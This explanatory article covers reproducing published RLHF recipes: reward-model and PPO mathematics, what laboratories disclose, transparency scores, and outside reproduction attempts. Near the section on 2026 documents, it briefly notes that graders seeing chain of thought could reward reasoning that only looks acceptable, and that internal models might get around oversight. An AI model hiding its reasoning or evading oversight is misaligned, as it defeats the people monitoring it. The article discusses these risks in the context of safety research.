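# Reproducing the RLHF training recipes published by OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind

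## What an RLHF recipe contains and what counts as reproducing it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using human judgements of its outputs. People compare the model's responses, and a second model learns to predict their choices as a numerical score. Reinforcement learning then makes the language model more likely to produce responses that score well. The method is useful for goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as making a summary good or a refusal polite. It became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, have also used versions of it.

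Training has grown longer since then. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) treats RLHF as one part of post-training, which is all the work that turns a raw language model into a usable one. Post-training also includes training the model to imitate example answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. But the steps of the core RLHF recipe still come in the same order, and an outsider who wants to check a laboratory's claim about the recipe has to rebuild some or all of them.

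### The steps in order

An RLHF recipe starts with a pretrained model, which has learned to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains this model further on example responses, usually written by people. OpenAI's 2020 work on summarising Reddit posts used human-written summaries. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) openly reproduced that work, with 116,722 of these summaries in its training set.

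Developers then make two copies of the SFT model. They train one, called the policy, which assigns probabilities to responses. They freeze the other as the reference model and penalise the policy for departing from it.

Developers next collect preference pairs by sampling two responses to one prompt and having a labeller mark the better one. Comparing responses is easier than writing them, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) adds that qualities such as tone or safety rarely have a single correct response to write down. Comparing is also easier than grading, since *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), in which OpenAI applied the method to GPT-2, found that people struggled to give consistent absolute scores. Labellers for that paper picked the best of four responses, which spread the effort of reading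 the prompt over more options.

The labels were still noisy. On four-way choices, where guessing would produce 25 per cent agreement, the authors agreed with one another about 60 per cent of the time. They agreed with their hired labellers 38 per cent of the time on sentiment and 46 per cent on Reddit summaries. A team that collects fresh labels for the same prompts will therefore get a somewhat different dataset, even if it follows the original instructions exactly.

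The reward model is trained on the labels to score responses. It is usually a copy of the SFT model whose last layer outputs one number instead of next-token probabilities. Anthropic calls it a preference model. Its scores replace human labels in the last stage, where paying people to judge every response would be unaffordable. In the summarisation recipe, the policy generated a million responses during training, while the reward model was trained on some 93,000 labelled pairs.

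In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the policy responds to a prompt, the reward model scores the response, and an update rule called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes the policy more likely to produce high-scoring responses.

### How comparisons become a score

The usual reward loss rests on a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that the chance of a labeller preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two scores:

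P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the response that the labeller chose, y⁻ the one that the labeller rejected, and r(x, y) the reward model's score for response y to prompt x. The logistic function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimises

loss = −E[ log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) ]

where E is the average over all labelled pairs and log is the natural logarithm. When the two scores are equal, the predicted chance of the labeller's choice is one half and the pair contributes 0.69 to the loss. If the chosen response is ahead by 2, the predicted chance is 0.88 and the contribution falls to 0.13; if it is behind by 2, the contribution is 2.13. The four-way version that Ziegler and colleagues used puts e to the power of the chosen score over the sum of the same quantity for all four responses. With only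 two responses that fraction reduces to the formula above.

As Liu and colleagues point out, this loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. A raw score therefore has no meaning by itself, and developers have to choose the zero point themselves. OpenAI did so differently in its two early recipes. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled the scores to mean 0 and variance 1 on responses from the original language model, whereas in the 2020 summarisation work, OpenAI shifted them so that the human-written summaries averaged 0. The next step weighs the score against a penalty, so outsiders need both the scale of the scores and the weight of the penalty to reproduce it.

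### The penalised reward, token by token

Training on the score alone tends to push the policy into text where the score is no longer a good guide. The recipe therefore subtracts a penalty:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

In this formula, π(y | x) is the probability that the policy assigns to response y given prompt x, π_ref(y | x) is the reference model's probability for the same response, and β is a positive number that sets the penalty's strength. The average of the logarithm over responses the policy generates is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between policy and reference, so the penalty is called a KL penalty. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero when the two agree. Developers estimate it from samples in several ways, which do not all behave alike.

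Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy's outputs varied and within the region where the reward model is valid. In their style tasks, it also helped define the task, because labellers judged only style and the penalty was meant to keep the text coherent and on topic.

A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model is a sum of differences, one per token. Code can therefore apply the penalty at every token and add the reward model's score at the last. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a close study of OpenAI's 2019 code, gives an example with a three-token response. The policy's log-probabilities minus the reference model's are −0.3315, −0.0426 and 0.6351, and the reward model scores the response 0.4. With β = 0.15, the starting value in OpenAI's style tasks,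 the rewards are as follows:

| Token | Log-probability difference | −β × difference | Reward-model score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.3315 | 0.0497 | none | 0.050 |
| 2 | −0.0426 | 0.0064 | none | 0.006 |
| 3 | 0.6351 | −0.0953 | 0.4 | 0.305 |

The policy has become less likely than the reference model to produce tokens 1 and 2, so the penalty term slightly raises the reward for each of them. It lowers the reward for token 3. Over the whole response, the differences add up to 0.261 and the penalty is 0.039, which reduces the total reward from 0.4 to 0.361.

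The prose of the Hugging Face post omits the minus sign and has β times the difference added to the score. Anyone who followed it literally would get −0.050, −0.006 and 0.495, and would reward the policy for moving away from the reference model. The equations in the 2024 paper by Huang and colleagues and the 2019 paper by Ziegler and colleagues show that β times the KL term should be subtracted. Sample logs in a later version of the post, ICLR Blogposts' *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, are consistent with this. One response there has a score of 2.09, a KL of 19.45 and a total reward of 1.50, which is what subtraction gives at a β of about 0.03. So the error was in the explanation and the runs were sound, but a reader could not have known that from the explanation alone.

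### PPO's limit on each update

John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI introduced PPO in 2017. The policy generates a batch of responses, and training then makes several passes over that batch before the policy generates another. Both OpenAI's 2019 recipe and the 2024 rebuild of the summarisation work make four passes. During them the policy moves away from the version of itself that produced the responses, and PPO limits the profit from moving far. Training maximises

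E[ min( qₜ · Aₜ , clip(qₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aₜ ) ]

where E is the average over the tokens in the batch. The ratio qₜ is the probability that the current policy gives to token t, divided by the probability that the policy gave it when generating the response, so it starts at 1. Aₜ is the advantage: how much more reward followed from token t than expected. The expectation comes from a value function, a further network that forecasts the reward still to come. The clip operation holds qₜ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, with ε = 0.2 in these recipes, and min takes the smaller of the two products.

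If the value function had forecast 0.2 for the third token of the example, the reward of 0.305 would give an advantage of 0.105. If the whole difference of 0.6351 arose since the policy generated the response, the ratio is e^0.6351, or 1.89. The unclipped product is then 0.198, and the clipped product is 1.2 times 0.105, or 0.126. PPO uses the smaller product, 0.126. Making the token more probable would not increase that figure, so this token no longer pushes the policy further. If the advantage had been −0.105, the smaller product would have been the unclipped −0.198, and training would have continued to lower the token's probability. Clipping therefore stops updates from extending a change that has already gone far in the direction the advantage favors, but still allows updates that reverse the change.

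PPO's clip discourages large changes from the policy that generated the current batch, while the KL penalty discourages drift from the frozen reference model over the whole run. Even if the policy changes only slightly in each batch, it can end up far from where it started after the roughly 2,000 batches of the summarisation recipe.

These equations leave many details unspecified. Huang and colleagues listed more than 20, including where to cut a post that is too long and which token to read the score from. They had to guess some of them. They suspected but could not confirm that OpenAI gave a fixed score of −1 to any summary without an end marker, and they inferred from the size of the dataset that OpenAI had reused its prompts several times.

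### Rerunning, reproducing, replicating

Outsiders can check a recipe by rerunning the laboratory's released code on its released data, or by writing their own code from the published description and trying to get the same result. They can also test whether the finding holds with other models, data or judges.

Rerunning code shows whether it produces the reported numbers, but it also repeats any mistakes in the code. Rerunning also requires the original materials to still be available. By 2023, some of the data behind OpenAI's 2019 code had been corrupted or lost, and the Hugging Face team had to substitute similar datasets.

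Reproducing a result from a paper's description tests whether the description is accurate as well as whether the result holds. OpenAI's 2020 summarisation paper gives the spread of the random starting weights in the reward model's last layer as 1/(d + 1), where d is the width of the model's internal vectors, but the released code uses 1/√(d + 1). For the GPT-2 model in the 2019 work, which has a width of 1,280, the two values differ by a factor of about 36. Huang and colleagues noticed the discrepancy because they could compare the paper with the code.

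Replicating a finding with new ingredients gives the best evidence of how widely it holds. But a failed replication is hard to interpret, because any of the changed ingredients could be the cause.

Official definitions are of limited help here. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis, and replicability as consistent results across studies that each obtained their own data. ACM, the professional society for computing, used the two words nearly the other way round until 2020. Under its old rules, in *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020), a paper's results were "replicated" if another team obtained them partly with the authors' code or data, and "reproduced" if the team used neither. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped the terms.

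ACM and the National Academies still disagree about a common case in RLHF, in which a team writes new code from a paper and runs it on the laboratory's original data. ACM counts input datasets, like code, among the authors' own materials, so it would now call a successful attempt a reproduction. Under the National Academies' definitions, it is neither a reproduction nor a replication, because it combines new code with the original data. Practitioners use the terms even more loosely, and the Hugging Face post describes the same effort as both a reproduction and a 1:1 replication. It is least confusing to use "reproduce" for obtaining a laboratory's own result again, whether from its code or from its description, and "replicate" for finding the same pattern with new models, data or judges.

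A reproduction also needs a standard for how closely its results must match the original. The National Academies expect near-identical numbers in many computational reruns but accept a range of variation for some questions. In some fields, including deep learning, researchers are still working out what that range should be. The Academies judge a replication by whether the results agree given the uncertainty in the system under study, but in RLHF the original laboratory may never have measured that uncertainty. Ziegler and colleagues left error bars off their human evaluations because they had no estimate of the largest source of variance, the randomness between training runs. They also saw runs with the same β and different random seeds finish at quite different distances from the original model. Without an estimate of that variance, nobody can tell whether an outside team whose result differs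 by a few points has failed to reproduce the original.

### Four labels and a hard case

Four labels are enough to record where a laboratory's claim stands.

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Matched | Outsiders obtained the laboratory's own curves or numbers under closely controlled conditions. |
| Finding replicated | Outsiders saw the same pattern with other models, data or judges. |
| Reimplemented only | Outside code for the method exists, but nobody has tested the laboratory's reported result against it. |
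| Laboratory report only | No outside test has come to light. |

Each label applies to a single claim, because one paper can contain both a training curve that outsiders have matched and a human preference rate that nobody has checked. The labels are not ranked from weak to strong. A match shows that the original numbers were real, but they may still depend on one model and one dataset. A replicated finding can hold widely even if the original figures were off. "Reimplemented only" is the easiest label to overrate, because a popular software library with a working PPO trainer looks like confirmation but shows only that the method runs.

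Suppose a laboratory reports that people prefer summaries written by larger policies, and an outside team finds the same upward trend using models from a different family and an AI judge instead of people. This counts as "finding replicated". Huang and colleagues did roughly this with the open Pythia models and GPT-3.5 as the judge. "Matched" does not apply because the base model and the judge both differ from the laboratory's, and a win rate according to GPT-3.5 is not the same quantity as a win rate according to people. "Reimplemented only" does not apply either, because the team tested the pattern.

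Using an AI judge in place of human judges may change what is being measured. RLHF is supposed to track human preference, and an AI judge may favour traits, such as length, that people care less about. In the 2024 study, the smallest reward model had learned from human labels but agreed with GPT-3.5 only about 40 per cent of the time, less than the 50 per cent expected by chance. The two larger ones agreed 73 and 77 per cent of the time. Either the smallest reward model was poor or the judge and the labellers had different preferences, and these figures don't show which.

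The objection rules out carrying over any particular number. It is weaker against the direction of the trend, because the judge's bias could produce the trend by itself only if it grew with policy size. That could happen if larger policies wrote longer summaries, but a team can check this by comparing summaries of similar length. The reasonable entry is therefore "finding replicated", with the AI judge named beside it. The claim that people prefer the larger policies' summaries keeps its existing label until someone tests it with human judges.

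## What OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind have released

The label a claim can earn depends first on what the laboratory published. A team can try to match the original results if it has the original code, preference pairs and weights, but a product report alone may not even identify the algorithm. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind have each ranged from publishing nearly everything to publishing almost nothing, and for their flagship products they have moved steadily towards product reports with little detail.

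### The research papers

This line of work starts with *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a joint OpenAI and DeepMind paper that trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on people's choices between short video clips. OpenAI then applied the method to language models, first in a paper on GPT-2 by Ziegler and colleagues and then in *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), which summarised Reddit posts. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

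Anthropic published its two main papers in 2022. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues) used human labels throughout, while *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues) had a model judge harmlessness using written principles. DeepMind's *Improving Alignment of Dialogue Agents via Targeted Human Judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) described a chatbot called Sparrow. Since 2024 the laboratory, now Google DeepMind, has also published technical reports with Gemma, a family of models that anyone can download.

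The table lists what the labs released with each publication. Hyperparameters are settings developers choose before training, such as the learning rate or the penalty strength β.

| Publication | Code | Preference data | Model weights | Hyperparameters | Labeller instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | A separate implementation, RL-Teacher | No | No | Yes | Yes |
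| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Yes, for training | Yes | GPT-2 base model | Yes | Yes |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | For running the models | Yes | Yes, at 1.3 billion parameters | Yes | Yes |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Helpful and harmless assistant, 2022 | No | Yes | No | In part | Yes |
| Constitutional AI, 2022 | No | No | No | In part | Principles and prompts for the AI labeller |
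| Sparrow, 2022 | No | No | No | In part | Yes |
| Gemma reports, from 2024 | For running and fine-tuning the models | No | Yes | Not for RLHF | No |

Only the 2019 language paper came with both the RLHF training code and the labels. By 2023, Huang and colleagues could run that code on only one type of rented machine, and lost data caused further trouble.

The two right-hand columns stay fairly full until 2022, but the later papers were less open in practice than this suggests. InstructGPT's learning rates apply to GPT-3 models whose weights outsiders have never had, and to prompts they have never seen. For anyone training another model, those settings are a starting point for a search. The labeller instructions are easier to reuse because a new team can give them to its own labellers, though the resulting labels may differ somewhat.

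Unlike the other 2022 publications, Anthropic's helpful and harmless paper released its preference pairs but not its models. Outsiders can therefore train a reward model on Anthropic's own labels but cannot compare it with Anthropic's reward model. For Gemma, Google released the model but not the preference data, so anyone can study the finished model in detail, but nobody outside Google can retrain it from the same preferences.

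### From papers to product reports

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) disclosed less about training than the company's earlier papers had. It confirmed that OpenAI had fine-tuned GPT-4 with RLHF but withheld the architecture, model size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4". By that October, the decision had become a standard example of declining openness. *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, cited OpenAI as a company that had said outright that it would not be transparent.

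The GPT-4 report describes one part of the reward. OpenAI used GPT-4 itself to build classifiers, which it called rule-based reward models. Each classifier read a prompt, a response and a written rubric, then decided whether the model had refused properly, refused badly or answered. That decision provided an extra reward alongside the learned one. OpenAI did not publish the relative weight of the two rewards, and without it nobody can reconstruct the total reward that the policy was trained to maximise.

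Later documents also name the kinds of training but leave out the quantities. In the system card for o3, a 2025 model, OpenAI described the model's capabilities and risks and wrote that its o-series models "are trained with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought", the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Stanford researchers later asked OpenAI to list every stage in o3's development. According to the *OpenAI Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), OpenAI pointed to the card and to its launch post, which said that it had "pushed an additional order of magnitude" in training compute and in reasoning at the time of use. CRFM's scorers judged that this contained no substantive information about stages.

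OpenAI has also released a family of open-weight models, gpt-oss. OpenAI's *gpt oss* card gives much more detail about the architecture and pretraining than about the reinforcement learning. It specifies that each attention head has a learned bias in the denominator of its softmax, that the tokenizer has 201,088 tokens, and that the pretraining text leaned towards science, coding and general knowledge. For the reinforcement learning, OpenAI wrote that it used techniques similar to those for o3, which refers the reader back to the sentence on o3 above.

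Anthropic disclosed a little more about Claude 4, also from 2025. Its system card lists human feedback, Constitutional AI and training for selected character traits. It also mentions crowd workers, whose tasks include "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", so human comparisons evidently still played some part. Anthropic did not say how large a part, or at what point in the sequence. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 lists supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning, and says that the rewards included both checkable answers and model-generated judgements. It also says that changes to the algorithm made long runs more stable, but doesn't name the algorithm.

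All three laboratories have described the reward for their flagship models by category, but these passages don't name the update rule. PPO is a reasonable guess for the older models but a more speculative one for the newer models, and the strength of any KL penalty is unknown.

The documents released in 2026 cover safety at greater length than earlier ones. Anthropic (2026) publishes a summary of each model in its Transparency Hub. It introduced the 2 October version, which begins with Claude Sonnet 5.5, as covering capabilities, safety evaluations and deployment safeguards, but did not list the training recipe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) does disclose that automated graders, the programs or models that assign the reward, do not see the model's chain of thought during reinforcement learning. This matters because safety researchers want to read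 that reasoning for signs of trouble, and a grader that saw it could end up rewarding reasoning that merely looks acceptable.

Outsiders cannot check the statement because it concerns what went into a scoring program during a training run inside OpenAI, and the finished model carries no clear trace of it. An outside team could train a small model both ways and show that the choice makes a difference. That would be useful, but it would not show which way OpenAI did it. The claim belongs under "laboratory report only", and probably will for as long as the training code stays private.

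### Scores for openness

Two projects have tried to record systematically what developers disclose. One is *Opening up ChatGPT* (Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse, 2023), a paper from Radboud University with a public tracker that compares ChatGPT with models whose makers call them open. The tracker rates RLHF data and RLHF weights separately, and marks ChatGPT as closed on both. The other models were often not much better on data. Few of their makers shared what they had used for instruction tuning, the stage that uses most of the human labelling.

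The larger effort is an annual index. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies, each on one main model, using 100 yes-or-no questions. Two scorers answered every question separately, agreed 89.4 per cent of the time and settled the rest by discussion. The average score was just under 41. The points for each group of questions in the table below come from the index's percentages.

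| | OpenAI (o3) | Anthropic (Claude 4) | Google (Gemini 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total out of 100 | 35 | 46 | 41 |
| Change since 2024 | −14 | −5 | −6 |
| How the company acquired its data (12 questions) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Size, make-up and accessibility of the data (5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Computing resources (9) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Basic facts about the model (4) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The methods questions closest to an RLHF recipe are whether the developer discloses all the stages of training, explains the objective of each stage, and releases code that lets others train and run the model. OpenAI scored zero on all three, and also on the instructions it gives to people who produce data and on their pay, location and protections. It earned one of the 34 points for everything that goes into building a model, for naming its web crawler and telling site owners how to block it.

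Anthropic must have scored zero on the methods group too, because Wan and colleagues gave it at most three points on the same 34 questions, and it earned three for data acquisition. The published breakdown by company covers only the larger groups of questions, so it does not show Google's methods score.

The index requires so little detail that a zero means even an outline of the recipe is missing or incomplete. Its model answer on training stages is a single sentence listing pretraining, instruction tuning, RLHF, domain-specific fine-tuning and safety training. For the objective of the RLHF stage, it is enough to say that the stage aligns outputs with human preference judgements. The training code need not match what the company runs internally. A developer could earn all three points without revealing its β, its reward model's accuracy or its update rule, and nobody could reproduce its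 training from the answers.

OpenAI's score fell by 14 points, but a company could have lost points in this edition while publishing as much as before, because the questions changed. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Wan and colleagues report that 55 of the 100 questions are new, only nine are unchanged, and several are stricter. The questions on training methods stayed largely the same, so they give better evidence of a change in disclosure. About half the companies now disclose their training stages and objectives, fewer than in earlier editions.

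OpenAI and Google wrote their own submissions to the index. Anthropic did not, so the index team compiled one from public documents, with help from an AI agent, and let Anthropic respond. Companies that prepare their own reports tend to score higher, so this difference should, if anything, have lowered Anthropic's score. That makes it harder to attribute Anthropic's lead over the other two to how the information was collected.

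According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, the scorers knew that Anthropic's earlier RLHF papers set out labeller instructions in detail, but they gave Claude 4 no point for this because they could not tell whether Anthropic still used those instructions. The 2022 papers in the first table are good evidence about the models of that year, but for the same reason they may not describe how Anthropic trains Claude today.

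### The case for withholding, and the replies

Competition is the reason the laboratories give most plainly for withholding details. In 11 of the first 18 entries in the report on Claude 4, Anthropic declines to give some or all of the information, saying that it is proprietary and that secrecy protects "competitive advantages and intellectual property". The entries cover topics such as the size of the training data and the purpose of synthetic data. OpenAI cited both competition and safety for withholding details of GPT-4. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told *The Verge* in March 2023 that competition was the more important reason at the time, but that he expected safety to matter more later.

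The commercial argument has some merit. Lambert describes leading research in this area as "often hidden within large technology companies" and notes that training can involve teams of tens to hundreds of people. A rival that could skip those companies' failed experiments would save a significant amount of money.

IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing what goes into building a model and 95 points overall, so a company can publish these facts and survive. Wan and colleagues conclude from the spread of scores that openness is largely a choice, though the index doesn't measure how much OpenAI would lose by being as open as IBM. IBM is not competing to have the strongest general model, and it sells mainly to businesses, which may ask their suppliers for this kind of documentation. The four business-focused companies in the index averaged around five times as many of those 34 points as the rest.

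John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and led its post-training work, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in May 2024 that post-training gives a company something of a moat, because it is a complex operation that needs many skilled people and a lot of tacit and organisational knowledge. If he is right, a published recipe would help rivals and outside replicators less than the secrecy implies, because much of what makes it work is not in any document that a laboratory could release. Huang and colleagues had code to consult and still compiled a long list of unstated details, which suggests that this unwritten part is large.

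Fear of lawsuits is another motive for withholding details, though companies rarely cite it. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright litigation discourages companies from describing their training data, and Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one such case. This plausibly explains why companies don't disclose the books and web pages they use, but it hardly explains why they omit learning rates or penalty weights, since these don't infringe copyright.

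The safety argument against publishing is that details of a powerful model help people who would build or misuse one without safeguards. This argument is strongest for methods that make models more capable, which reinforcement learning increasingly does. It is weaker for the parts of RLHF that teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, since other developers could use them to make their own models safer. A critic can add that safety is also a reason to publish, because a claim that training made a model safe is more credible if others can test it. The index team points out that Anthropic and Google cite security when they withhold other information, but have described how they protect their model weights from theft. This shows that the two companies can tell useful descriptions from dangerous ones, though it doesn't settle which details of training methods are safe to publish.

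Privacy is a good reason to withhold many of InstructGPT's prompts, which came from customers of OpenAI's API who had not written them for publication. Stiennon and colleagues used Reddit posts that were already public, and Anthropic's helpful and harmless data came from conversations that crowd workers held for the purpose, so both could release their comparisons with less risk. Privacy is a poor reason to withhold the instructions to labellers, which contain no customer text. It is also a poor reason to withhold the information about labellers that the index covers (their pay, the countries where at least a quarter of them work, and the protections they have), because it is aggregate and would not identify anyone. Anthropic has also published an anonymised analysis of a million consumer conversations, which suggests that even sensitive text can be released in summary.

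### What auditors and regulators can see

A laboratory could also show its recipe only to a few trusted outsiders. Outsiders already have some access, but mostly to the models. Before releasing o3, OpenAI gave early checkpoints and the final candidates to outside assessors, including METR, a non-profit that tests for dangerous autonomous abilities, and Apollo Research, which tests for deception. The American and British government institutes for AI safety and security also had early access, and the British one could test an early version of the safeguards. Assessors can use a checkpoint to see how training changed the model's behaviour, but they can't see the reward that caused the change. All three laboratories scored zero in the index on whether any independent party has direct access to the training data, which means that none of them had named one.

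New laws are leading companies to publish more documents, mainly about risk. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI says the framework covers assessing and reducing catastrophic and systemic risks from its released models and, in some cases, from models used internally that might get around oversight. The Californian act calls for large developers to provide safety frameworks, summaries of risk assessments and reports of serious incidents, but a company could comply fully without disclosing what its reward model was trained on.

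European law comes closer to requiring disclosure. Annex XI of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training methods, key design choices and what the model "is designed to optimise for", which nearly amounts to asking for the reward. Developers must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request, but the Act binds officials to keep trade secrets confidential, so a regulator might learn the recipe without being able to share it with researchers. The code of practice has had little visible effect on public disclosure so far. Its signatories score slightly higher in the index than other companies, but Wan and colleagues trace most of the difference to matters such as usage policies. Training data and compute have stayed opaque through all three editions of the index, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* calls the consistently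 opaque areas "ripe for policy intervention".

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Whether they learn anything about the recipe will depend on the terms of their access. An evaluator who can only question a model is in the same position as the assessors of o3. An evaluator who can also read the reward code and a training run's logs could confirm that OpenAI's graders never received the chain of thought, which no outside experiment can do. That would still fall short of a reproduction that matches the original, and others could build on the work only if the laboratory let the evaluator publish the details.

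## Reproducing the early recipes, 2017 to 2020

*Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (Matthew Rahtz, 2018) describes his attempt to rebuild the 2017 video-clip method of Christiano and colleagues. He had planned a three-month side project, but it took eight months and about $850 of rented computing. Getting the program to work on a task he had thought easy took four times as long as writing the first version.

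He ended up with agents that could beat the computer at Pong and move a dot to the centre of a square. His account gives no scores to compare with those in the 2017 paper, so on this evidence the paper's results are "reimplemented only".

The agent and the reward predictor, a forerunner of the reward model, both learned from screen images, but Rahtz had forgotten to put the predictor's images on a standard scale. He took a couple of months to find the mistake, and the predictor's accuracy looked fine throughout. He found it only because subtracting each frame from the next helped more than it should have. By removing the background, the subtraction had hidden the scaling error. Later he corrected a fault in the predictor's dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. The correction broke training completely, again with no change in the predictor's accuracy.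 Near the end he reran settings he believed were sound, and they succeeded in one run out of three.

People who rebuilt OpenAI's language-model recipes had many of the same troubles, though they also had some of OpenAI's code to compare with.

### Matching the 2019 curves

In 2023 Huang and colleagues at Hugging Face rewrote OpenAI's 2019 TensorFlow program in PyTorch, another software library. They concentrated on two style tasks, in which the policy continues a book passage for 24 tokens and the reward model favours either cheerful text (sentiment) or vivid text (descriptiveness). They ran the old and new programs, and the learning curves, which plot reward over the course of training, were nearly identical on both tasks.

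The old program was hard to run. It splits every batch across eight GPUs and cannot process a batch in smaller pieces, so a single GPU runs out of memory. Eight Nvidia V100s with 16 GB each also ran out, and its old version of TensorFlow did not work with the newer A100. That left eight V100s with 32 GB each, which only Amazon rented out, at $31.21 an hour.

Both programs ran on public substitutes for the lost training text, which the team warned might have affected performance. The match is therefore very good evidence that the two programs do the same thing, but somewhat weaker evidence about OpenAI's 2019 results.

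The released program's learning curves count as "matched", but the main results in the 2019 paper do not. Ziegler and colleagues obtained those results with the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, while the code they released works only with the 124-million version. The results were also human judgements, in which people preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88 per cent of the time for sentiment and 86 per cent for descriptiveness. The Hugging Face team did not repeat these evaluations, so the preference rates remain "reimplemented only".

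### Where epsilon enters Adam

One obstacle to a match was that the TensorFlow and PyTorch libraries implement Adam, a standard optimiser, slightly differently. Both programs used Adam to turn gradients into changes to a model's weights.

For every weight, Adam keeps a running average mₜ of the gradient and another, vₜ, of the squared gradient. It divides the first by the square root of the second, so that weights with small gradients still move. Both averages start at zero and are too small at first, so Adam corrects them by dividing by 1 − β₁ᵗ and 1 − β₂ᵗ, where t counts the steps and β₁ and β₂ set how quickly old gradients fade. (They have nothing to do with the β of the KL penalty.) A small constant ε, also unrelated to PPO's clipping limit, keeps the divisor away from zero. PyTorch adds ε after correcting vₜ:

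θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − α · [ mₜ / (1 − β₁ᵗ) ] / [ √( vₜ / (1 − β₂ᵗ) ) + ε ]

Here θ is the weight and α the learning rate. Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by √(1 − β₂ᵗ) gives

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − α · [ mₜ / (1 − β₁ᵗ) ] · √(1 − β₂ᵗ) / [ √vₜ + ε · √(1 − β₂ᵗ) ]

TensorFlow adds ε to the uncorrected √vₜ instead:

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − α · [ mₜ / (1 − β₁ᵗ) ] · √(1 − β₂ᵗ) / [ √vₜ + ε ]

The two updates differ only in the last term. At the usual β₂ of 0.999, the factor √(1 − β₂ᵗ) is 0.03 at step 1, 0.31 at step 100 and 0.80 at step 1,000. PyTorch's ε is therefore effectively about 32 times smaller than TensorFlow's at the first step, and the difference shrinks as training continues.

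If ε is 0.00001 and a weight's first gradient is 0.0001, PyTorch moves the weight by 0.91 times the learning rate and TensorFlow moves it by 0.24 times. If the first gradient is 0.01, the figures are 1.00 and 0.97. The mismatch therefore matters early in training, for weights with small gradients. Both formulas appear in the paper that introduced Adam, so neither library has a bug.

To measure the effect, Huang and colleagues saved the prompts, responses and rewards from a run of OpenAI's program and trained on them in PyTorch, once with PyTorch's own Adam and once with a TensorFlow-style version they had written. The table shows how far the policy had moved after two passes.

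| | OpenAI's program | PyTorch's Adam | TensorFlow-style Adam in PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL from the starting policy | 0.0004 | 0.0024 | 0.0004 |
| Share of probability ratios clipped | 0.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Largest probability ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Smallest probability ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

With PyTorch's Adam, one token became 1.81 times as probable, although PPO's clipping limit was 1.2. Clipping takes effect only after a token passes the limit, so a single large step can go well beyond it.

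The smallest GPT-2 performed about equally well with either version of Adam. PyTorch's version made more aggressive updates to GPT-2 XL, the largest model, and in one sentiment run the KL from the reference model spiked to 17.5, against a target of 6. A team could therefore test its rewrite on a small model and discover the problem only after scaling up. The 2019 paper names Adam and gives learning rates but, understandably, does not specify where the library adds ε.

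### The summarisation result that did not come back

Ziegler and colleagues had also trained GPT-2 to summarise, and described the results as "smart copiers". The policy copied whole sentences from the source, 71 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 per cent for news articles, but it skipped uninformative openings. Its summaries of Reddit posts began with the post's first three words 28 per cent of the time, but only 0.2 per cent of the time when the post opened with "hi", "so" or a similar word.

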